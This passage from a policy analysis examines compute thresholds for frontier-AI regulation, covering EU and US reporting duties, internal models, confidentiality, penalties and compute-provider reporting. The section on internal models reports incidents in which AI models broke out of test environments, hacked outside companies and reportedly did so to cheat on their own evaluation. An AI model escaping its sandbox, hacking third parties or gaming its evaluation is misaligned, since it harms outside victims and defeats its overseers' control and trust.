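Growth in compute creates the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes according to the 2017 to 2023 pattern, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

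| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ | Total above 10²⁷ | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

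The method fit past data well. It estimated that 23 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found, and its intervals contained the actual numbers for 2020 to 2023. By April 2025, there were about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months, and at that rate the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, which is above the median forecast but within the interval.

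Compute use in the largest training runs looks to be growing more slowly than forecast. The median forecast is for two models above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, but the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4, used about half that amount. This is weak evidence because developers are secretive, and the forecast's interval includes zero such models.

The forecasts are only a rough guide to a regulator's workload. Kumar and Manning included models released only in China, which EU and US rules would not cover, and image and video generators, which may not count as general-purpose. They left out models that other companies modify, some of which could come under the EU rules. Their data cover only notable models, so the median forecasts are probably too low.

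In the median forecast, the number of new models caught by the EU threshold rises from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028. Erben and colleagues' own projection for the period to August 2026 ranges from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to be useful for planning an office.

### Should the EU raise its threshold?

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold as technology develops. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10²⁶. They thought the current threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and wanted regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. The centre published the study as outside advice, not as the Commission's position.

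The wording of the Act gives some support to Erben and colleagues' proposal for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced" general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving target, because lawmakers who meant the most advanced models at a fixed date would have named the date. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the current threshold. Keeping the same ratio to Grok 4 would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

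But the Act also mentions improvements in algorithms as a reason to update the threshold, and those are a reason to lower it. Raising it to 10²⁶ would have exempted 28 of the roughly 30 models above 10²⁵ in April 2025. On the median forecasts, it would exempt 53 of 77 by the end of 2026. Some of these will be more capable than any model that existed when lawmakers chose the number. Whether that matters depends on if the Act is meant to cover the newest models or any model that has reached a dangerous level, which Erben and colleagues list as an open question for policymakers.

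Capacity became a more pressing issue on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days earlier, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With 32 new models a year, it would have slightly more than one employee for each, before counting the models already on the market.

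Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the threshold remained at 10²⁵ FLOP, which Ansari's September 2026 survey lists as in force. Caputo had expected the number to matter more than the Act's word "presumed" suggests, because it makes clear who is covered, so the decision to leave it unchanged has consequences.

Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, with continuous monitoring by a permanent expert body. The compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so it roughly doubles between reviews. Since a run typically takes two to six months, they also want regulators to publish an expected range for future thresholds, so that a developer is not surprised by a rule change halfway through training.

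The Commission could keep the notification threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, since notifying takes developers little effort, and require full evaluations only for models that exceed 10²⁶ FLOP or produce surprising test results. This would follow Heim and Koessler's principle that crude measures can trigger duties that are easy to meet. But the Act attaches most of its duties for systemic risk to a single category, so the Commission would have to separate the two duties through codes of practice and enforcement priorities, or ask lawmakers to change the text.

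### Other triggers

Each of the main alternatives fixes some weakness of a fixed compute threshold and brings others.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | When it can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Every large training run, whoever carries it out | Distilled, specialised and heavily post-trained models below the number | Before training |
| Threshold relative to the largest run | The newest and largest models | Dangerous models that have fallen behind the leaders | Before training |
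| Pretraining loss | Gains from better algorithms as well as compute | Gains from reinforcement learning and inference | Once pre-training is under way |
| Capability test | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | Once there is a model to test |
| Number of users | Widely used models | Unreleased models and rare but severe misuse | After release |
| Revenue | Companies that can afford to comply | Rich start-ups with few sales | At any time |
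| Duties on the company | Internal models, experiments and security practices | Capable developers too small to qualify | At any time |

**A relative threshold** keeps regulators' workload steady. A threshold at one-tenth of the largest known training run would now be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But regulators have to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers could time their disclosures to move the threshold. A relative threshold also assumes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model rises as the largest run grows. If models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP can help with a pathogen, they remain dangerous after someone trains a larger model.

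Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a basis for safety limits shared between developers. Loss would reflect algorithmic improvements that a FLOP count misses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in response but pointed out that the measure does not reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 would therefore have been on the same side of any such limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worried that a limit on loss would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A regulator would also need a common test text, since OpenAI measured its models on its private code.

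**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what governments want to know. But they come too late to affect how a developer secures a model during training, and a developer can tune a model to a benchmark more easily than it can reduce the compute it uses. Governments also need another way to decide which models to test. Heim and Koessler therefore use a compute threshold to select models first, and then test the capabilities of those models.

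A **revenue test** like California's protects small companies more directly than a compute threshold does, because its protection does not weaken as chips get cheaper. But sales are a poor guide to danger, since a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model before it has sold anything. California deals with this by applying some duties to every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP and the heavier ones only to those with large revenues. New York applies its main duties only to developers that meet both tests.

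**Duties on the company** can cover all of a developer's computing, much of which is never counted toward a released model. SpaceXAI had about 620,000 H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025. At 34% utilisation, they could perform about 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, some thirteen times the estimate for Grok 4. The difference goes to experiments, other models and inference. A company-wide duty can also cover models used only inside the company, and regulators do not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. They still need a threshold for compute, spending or revenue to decide which companies qualify. A small company with an unusually efficient method would escape the duty, as it would under a fixed threshold for models.

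How a law combines its triggers matters as much as which ones it uses. Joining compute and revenue with "and", as New York does, shortens the list of regulated developers but misses more of those that should be on it. Joining triggers with "or" does the reverse. Some versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above a level of compute or cost, as well as models with similar capabilities. Transformer calls the similar-capabilities clause a fudge, since a developer can't be sure in advance whether its model qualifies, but defends it as a way to cover capable models that a compute threshold alone would miss.

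## Requiring developers to report

Officials learn nothing from a compute threshold until a law requires developers to report crossing it. The law's drafters have to decide which legal power it rests on, what developers must report, when and to whom, how confidential the reports will be, and what penalties developers face for not reporting.

### Legal power and the American attempt

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information about "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Developers had to report the training they were doing or planning, how they protected it from attack, who held the model's weights, how they guarded the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which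 testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws. Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models on it.

A president needs a statute to impose such a duty, and Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents make sure that industry can supply the country's defence. The Act allows the president to obtain information and require reports from any person when needed to administer it, including for studies of industry's capacity. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department said the government had to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure, because makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI. It also justified tests of whether models could help people develop biological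 weapons on defence grounds, arguing that industry had to prepare for enemies who might use the models.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that this went beyond what the Act allows. Earlier presidents had used the Act for shortages and production crises involving physical goods, and Mercatus read its definition of "national defense" as too narrow to support general regulation of AI. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* also raised constitutional questions about forced disclosure. No court settled the matter. The objection is weaker against reporting than it would be against a licence, because the Act's wording on information is broad and the reporting section forbade nothing. That wording easily covers a survey of an industry, but a permanent duty to hand over safety tests is harder to fit within it and would be legally safer in a separate law.

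On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. In September it proposed to replace the survey with regular reports. The proposal covered American citizens, residents and companies, including companies' foreign branches, and anyone else located in the United States.

| Step in the proposed rule | Deadline |
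|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs and clusters, including any planned for the next six months | 15 January, April, July and October |
| Answers to the department's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Corrected version of an incomplete filing | 14 days after the department asks |
| Answers to follow-up questions | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| Confirmation that there is nothing to report | Each of the seven quarters after a notice |

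The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. Under the order, the machines had to be in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The proposal dropped the single-site condition and raised the speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. A company could therefore no longer avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over several buildings connected by fast links, but it could if the links were slower.

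The reporting burden looked modest. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15 companies, each would spend about two months of one employee's time a year. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to using compute thresholds at all.

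The department never finalised the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal that November, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The government had collected one round of survey answers, plus whatever companies added later. It lost regular updates, notice of training planned for the next six months and mandatory disclosure of clusters. The survey answers date from early 2024 and describe models that newer ones have since replaced. Outsiders now rely on estimates such as Epoch AI's for the location and size of clusters.

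No federal duty has replaced the order's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's 2026 order, number 14409, expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but does not require licensing. In the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the Great American AI Act remain proposals. A duty in a federal statute would avoid the dispute over the Defense Production Act, and a new president could not revoke it alone. The EU's duty has that advantage because it is part of the AI Act itself.

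### When developers report

Reports filed before training are the most useful to a government that wants to act, because it can still ask for better security or prepare its own tests. They are also the least accurate, because plans change. Reports filed after training can be more accurate because the developer has logs of the run, but by then the weights exist and may have been stolen.

In the EU, providers must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after they discover that a model meets the threshold, as *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The duty applies as soon as a provider knows that the model will meet the threshold. Providers have to reserve chips before a large run, so they will usually know before training begins. In the same notification, the provider can argue that the model poses no systemic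 risk.

The American proposal required companies to report their plans for the next six months, but only on fixed dates, which left a gap. Suppose a company filed its notice on 15 April, decided the next day to train a model and started on 20 April. Its next notice would be due on 15 July, after 86 days of training. The department would then send its questions, and the answers could arrive in mid-August, after a 90-day run had ended. Few companies can organise a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a week, so the gap would rarely matter for honest developers, but a two-week deadline like the EU's closes it with little extra burden.

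California's SB 53 requires developers to report much later, by publishing a transparency report before or when they release a new model. It does not require them to announce training runs. Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53, including by tying reporting to release. Officials in either state could first learn of a model after the developer had been using it for months.

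The best schedule combines a notice before training with later updates. A developer could give notice once its plans exceed the threshold, report again if its compute estimate rises by more than 30% (the error the European Commission tolerates), and file final figures after training. Quarterly updates would then cover further training and changes in how the developer uses the model.

### Models that stay inside the company

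Reporting duties that begin at release don't cover models that a developer never releases. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reports that they did so to cheat on their own evaluation. OpenAI later disclosed that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the hack (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Anthropic and Google have reported similar incidents. Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

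Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models used only inside a company. Most of the Act's duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. The law firm Weil advises in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that a purely internal model is generally outside the Act, unless it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal models and tests them against the Act's exceptions.

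One exception covers models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Another covers research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that either exception covers an internal coding model. But if that model writes much of the software behind a public chatbot, it is hard to argue that the model is inessential to the product. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has clearly affected someone outside the laboratory, although it is less clear that an accidental escape counts as "testing".

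The American proposal avoided the problem because the duty to report began with the training run, whatever the company planned to do with the model. A law meant to cover internal models should also start the duty at training, or make first internal use a separate trigger.

California fills part of the gap in another way, by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the state's incident rules are narrower than they look. They cover a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that hacks another company without injuring anyone may fall outside both categories.

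### What the report contains

Most of these laws use a compute threshold to decide who must report and then never ask for the compute figure.

| Regime | Training compute | Clusters | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and 2024 proposal (revoked) | Whether a run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP | Existence, location and total computing power | Covered from the planning stage |
| EU AI Act | An estimate, with the method behind it | No general duty | Disputed |
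| California's SB 53 | No | No | Summaries of risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended | No | No | Similar to California |

Only the EU clearly asks developers for a compute figure. Their notification has to show that the model meets the threshold. They must also keep technical documentation that gives the compute and time used in training, and provide it on request to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance that most leading developers have signed, includes a standard form on which developers also state how they measured their compute.

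The American proposal required companies to identify each run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but its list of topics for follow-up questions did not include the amount of compute used. The list was a minimum, so the department could have added this. In California, a developer decides for itself whether it has crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer concludes that it has used 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes nothing, the state has no calculation to check. A one-page annual declaration from every developer above 10²⁵ FLOP would fix this and take little effort.

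A compute figure is still a poor guide to how much AI research is now automated, which is one of the things governments most want to know. Suppose two companies each report a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Staff design the experiments at the first company, while AI agents at the second propose, run and judge them around the clock, and people look at the results once a week. The second company may improve its models much faster and with much less supervision, but the two reports are identical. The EU's count also leaves out failed experiments, where much of this work takes place.

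Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls autonomous AI research one of the most consequential uses a company can make of its internal models. The AI Office included the automation of AI research in a review of developments it presented at a meeting of the Act's advisory forum on 16 November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October 2026 that companies disclose their AI-run research.

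Such a duty would need careful wording. If a law requires companies to report what share of research AI "leads", each company will define the term differently and their answers won't be comparable. Officials would do better to ask for information that companies' systems already record, such as how many experiments agents started without a person's approval, how many chip-hours those experiments used, and which decisions still need a human signature. Even this information would not show whether a researcher approves everything an agent suggests without reading it.

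Developers also have to report incidents, without waiting for the next quarterly report. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Who receives the reports

How much anyone can do with a report depends on who receives it. The American order used the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that surveys defence industries and runs export controls. California sends incident reports and summaries of internal risk to its Office of Emergency Services. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services. An emergency service is suited to handling disasters, but it is unlikely to employ people who can tell whether a developer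 has left reinforcement learning out of its compute estimate.

The EU's AI Office is the most specialised body receiving developers' reports. Before August 2026, it relied on discussions in which providers explained their practices and officials pressed for improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical compliance dialogues. The office still prefers them, but since 2 August it has also been able to demand documents and order changes.

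The office used the first of these powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal questions, under the heading "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not mention training compute. The Commission did not send these safety questions to every provider, because it had already been talking closely with some of them. More than 30 companies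 received questions about copyright.

Staffing limits what the office can do with the answers. The evaluation unit's 36 people have to read them, question the companies and test models. The research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Part-time experts can judge a difficult evaluation, but they cannot replace staff who read every filing.

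The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and their record on that duty gives some idea of how many developers comply without being prompted. Days after enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and another 20 models that probably should have had one. By that count, about a third were missing. Outsiders could find these gaps because the summaries are public. Nobody outside the Commission can do the same for compute notifications, so the office needs other ways to find out which developers have failed to notify it. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. A developer's employees are well placed to know that a large training run went unreported.

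### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about reporting this information. A rival that learned a model's parameter count, training data and compute could work out how efficiently the developer trains and copy its choices. A foreign intelligence service would be more interested in where the weights are stored and how the developer guards them.

The law already gives developers' confidential information substantial protection. The American proposal applied section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act to every answer. That section bars officials from disclosing confidential information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, and an official who deliberately breaks the rule faces up to a year in prison. According to Dataconomy's summary, Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to justify their requests, handle data securely and protect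 trade secrets and source code. California exempts developers' reports from its public records law. Developers there can also black out trade secrets in the documents they publish, if they explain the reason and keep the full version for five years.

These rules protect well against careless or dishonest officials but much less against hackers. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it, but proposed that companies send their notices by email. A single government database listing every large American cluster and the defences around each leading model would be a valuable target for spies.

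Governments can reduce the risk of exposing trade secrets by collecting less information. Total compute reveals little about a model, because many designs produce the same number. A run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, or one with half the parameters and twice the data. The government can therefore collect the total and leave the parameter count, data volume and security plans at the company, where inspectors can read them without taking copies. This would be less convenient for inspectors, and the company would have to keep those records unaltered. The trade-secret objection to reporting compute would then be weak, but it would remain serious for security plans and the results of dangerous-capability tests, which could guide an attacker or a would-be poisoner.

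Secrecy also has drawbacks. Because the 2024 survey answers were confidential, researchers could not use them to check their own estimates, and the public could not judge what was lost through the revocation. A regulator can limit these problems by publishing totals, such as the number of runs above each threshold and their combined compute, as long as the totals cover enough companies that no single company's figures can be worked out.

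### Penalties

The American reporting duty had weak penalties for companies. Under the Defense Production Act, wilfully refusing to report carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million. The fine is trivial by comparison, so any deterrence came from the threat of prison for the person responsible.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's original bill set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. A company that spends $70 million on a training run could pay such a fine without much trouble, though it would also have to explain the violation to customers and investors.

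The EU's fines can be far larger. Christoph calculates that for Alphabet, Google's parent, the ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act applies the same 3% ceiling to providers that ignore an information request. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for those cases, 1% or €7.5 million, but that figure comes from a separate article on fines for misleading national authorities.

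If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too, Euractiv reports. Under its guidelines, the Commission will also reward openness by placing more trust in companies that sign the code of practice, and it will ask more questions of those that don't, the most prominent of which is Meta.

The first real test concerns the summer's hacking incidents. The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In early December the Commission was still assessing their replies, and formal investigations could open before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The companies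 may argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised this doubt. An investigation could therefore settle whether the Act covers internal models before lawmakers do.

### A model report form

The form below draws on the EU and American duties and adds questions about internal use and AI-run research. Larkfield AI and its model are invented. The entries are what the company might have on file on 15 July 2027, two weeks after it finished training the model.

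| Item | Entry | When due | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and responsible person | Larkfield AI; its head of compute, who signs the form | Before training | Public |
| Decision and notification | Decided 1 February 2027; notified 11 February | Within two weeks of the decision | Regulator |
| Training dates | Pre-training 1 March to 23 May; reinforcement learning 24 May to 30 June | Planned dates before, actual dates after | Regulator |
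| Total training compute | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Estimate before, final figure after | Regulator; public only in combined totals |
| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | As above | Regulator |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write attempts and 6 × 10²⁴ to learn from them | As above | Regulator |
| Unpublished synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | As above | Regulator |
| Parameters and data | 500 billion parameters used per token; 30 trillion pre-training tokens | After training | Inspectors, at the company |
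| Check from the hardware | 40,000 H100s × 83 days at 35% utilisation = 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training | After training | Regulator |
| Reason for the difference | The chips repeated some calculations to save memory | After training | Regulator |
| Cluster | One site in Ohio, rented; peak speed 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | Before training | Regulator |
| Security of the weights | Outside audit on 20 January found two faults; both repaired | Before training | Result to regulator, details at the company |
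| Dangerous-capability tests | Biology and hacking tests complete; the model found 3 of 20 planted software flaws unaided | Before internal use and before release | Summary to regulator, details at the company |
| Internal use | Since 2 July, for writing code and planning experiments | Within two weeks of first use | Regulator |
| AI-run research | In April to June, older models started 31,000 of 52,000 experiments without human approval, using 2.4 million H100-hours | Every quarter | Regulator |
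| Incidents | One agent reached the internet from a test on 9 June; staff stopped it after 40 minutes | Within 72 hours | Regulator |

The method of counting determines whether the invented run crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. All the items together come to 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without the compute used to generate synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵, and Larkfield could claim that the threshold did not apply to it. A regulator that receives only a yes or no would not learn that the answer depended on which items were counted.

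The cluster's peak speed is well under the 10²⁰ FLOP per second at which the American order required owners to report, so the data centre's owner would not have had to declare it. The government would have depended entirely on Larkfield to disclose the run. The training total excludes the 2.4 million chip-hours of AI-run experiments, which come to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same utilisation.

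## Requiring compute providers to identify customers and report large use

Larkfield AI, the invented company in the model report form, rented its cluster, so the compute provider also has records of the training run. The provider knows who paid for the chips, how many the customer had and for how long. A government that requires providers to report heavy use can check the developer's report against the provider's, and can also learn of runs that developers never declared.

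Larkfield declared 40,000 H100s for 83 days of pre-training, or about 80 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour). The provider's figure for the same period may or may not match.

| Provider's figure | Likely explanation | What an official should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million chip-hours | Larkfield declared the right number of chips | Nothing more about quantity |
| 120 million | Larkfield also ran experiments or served users, or the run was larger than it declared | What the other 40 million chip-hours did |
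| 50 million | Larkfield used a second provider, or the first one's records are incomplete | Where the other chips were |
| 80 million, with no declaration from Larkfield | An undeclared training run, or heavy use for something else | Whether Larkfield was training a model |

Comparing Larkfield's report with the provider's is a useful check only if the provider takes its figure from its own billing system. If the provider asks Larkfield for the number, both reports will contain Larkfield's figure.

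### The provider as intermediary

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Other industries already play a similar role. Banks verify their customers' identities and try to stop money laundering, and airlines keep passenger records and refuse to board some people.

The proposal gives providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models, data and algorithms from theft. As a record keeper, it records who used how much compute, which can help investigators trace a harmful model to its developer. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and some of their declarations, such as the size of a training run. As an enforcer, it limits or ends access for customers that break the rules.

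Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government separately. They expect providers to keep most records private and release them only when legally required, for example by a warrant. But they think a government may want providers to report large training runs without being asked.

This approach appeals to regulators mainly because they have few companies to deal with. Far fewer companies can host advanced AI development than can run a bank, and one provider serves several AI developers and already knows which of its customers are large. Working through providers also gives regulators finer control than a ban on chip exports, since providers can reduce or suspend a customer's compute at any time.

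Providers have a commercial reason not to report large customers, because doing so can cost them revenue and break a promise of confidentiality. A legal duty helps because a provider can tell the customer that the law requires it to report and that competing providers have to report too.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues conclude that, besides estimating a customer's total compute, a provider can probably use its billing records and basic technical data to tell a large training run from inference, which is called workload classification. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't establish what kind of data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

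The proposal covers companies that rent out hardware for customers to use as they like. It leaves out companies that only sell access to a finished model, since their customers can't use that access to train a model of their own design.

In guidance on an earlier export rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that different parties may own a data centre's building, guard it, own the chips, manage their digital security and use them. A landlord who supplies only space and power may not know how many chips are in use. The reporting duty best suits the company that controls customers' access and bills them for chip time, while the landlord could keep a record of its tenants.

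### From a new account to a report

A reporting scheme for providers needs five steps.

1. **Identify the customer.** The provider checks the company's registration, address and source of payment, and traces its owners up to the ultimate parent. A reseller has to do the same for its own customers.
2. **Add up chip-hours.** The provider combines all accounts with the same ultimate owner, across all its data centres, and converts the total into FLOP.
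3. **Alert.** When the total for the past twelve months reaches a set fraction of the compute threshold, the provider's staff look at the account.
4. **Report.** Within a few days, the provider sends the regulator the customer's name and owners, the chips and dates, the estimated FLOP and any further chips that the customer has reserved.
5. **Keep the records** for several years, so that investigators can return to them after an incident.

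Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the provider must report when a customer reaches a quarter of it. An H100 at 34% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the threshold is about 83 million chip-hours and the provider must report at about 21 million. An invented customer, Marlow Systems, starts with 8,000 H100s and expands quickly. The table uses 30-day months.

| Month | H100s rented | Total chip-hours so far | Estimated FLOP at 34% utilisation | Range for 20% to 60% utilisation |
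|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 5.8 million | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 24,000 | 23.0 million | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 48,000 | 57.6 million | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

Marlow sets off the alert on day 56, near the end of the second month. If it keeps 48,000 chips, it will reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold around day 112, which gives the regulator eight weeks to ask questions. At 60% utilisation, it would reach the threshold on day 81. If it also used 8-bit arithmetic, it would do so about four days after the alert. A provider that calculates totals once a month, when it prepares its bills, could miss those four days, so it should count daily.

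The provider's estimate covers everything Marlow did with the chips. Marlow might reply that 40% of the chip-hours went to serving users, which would reduce its training compute at the end of the third month to about 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator can't confirm that split from billing records, but it can use them to identify whom to ask, and Marlow can be penalised if its reply is false.

A customer can also divide its work among providers. If Marlow rented equally from five of them, each would have supplied only a fifth of the total when Marlow reached 10²⁶ FLOP, and none would have reported it. Requiring reports at a tenth of the threshold would catch this, as long as the regulator can tell that all five reports concern the same company. It would also produce many more reports about companies that are only running chatbots. Splitting the work is somewhat less efficient because a single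 training job is hard to spread over distant sites, but the customer could still use one provider for its main run and another for experiments and synthetic data.

### The American proposal of 2024

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme of this kind for the United States, modelled on the "know your customer" rules for banks. The government and industry would agree on a compute threshold high enough to exclude most customers and would revise it as AI developed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report those that posed a high risk. Egan and Heim also saw the scheme as a way to close a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them.

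President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted part of the idea, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry it out. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. It would also have applied to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

The proposal did not cover American customers, so a foreign developer could have tried to avoid it by renting through an American shell company. It also would have told the government nothing about runs by American developers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the duty to domestic customers that use compute on the scale of leading developers. They also cautioned that some measures then under discussion might be too broad and breach confidentiality.

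The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs. The identity checks were based on a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021, so the department could have continued with them.

Customer identification then reappeared as a condition of chip exports. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) opened a route for selling some advanced chips to China, provided the buyer uses "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. Such checks are worth little if the government can't inspect the company that performs them, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) questions whether American officials can audit these conditions once both the chips and their users are in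 China.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

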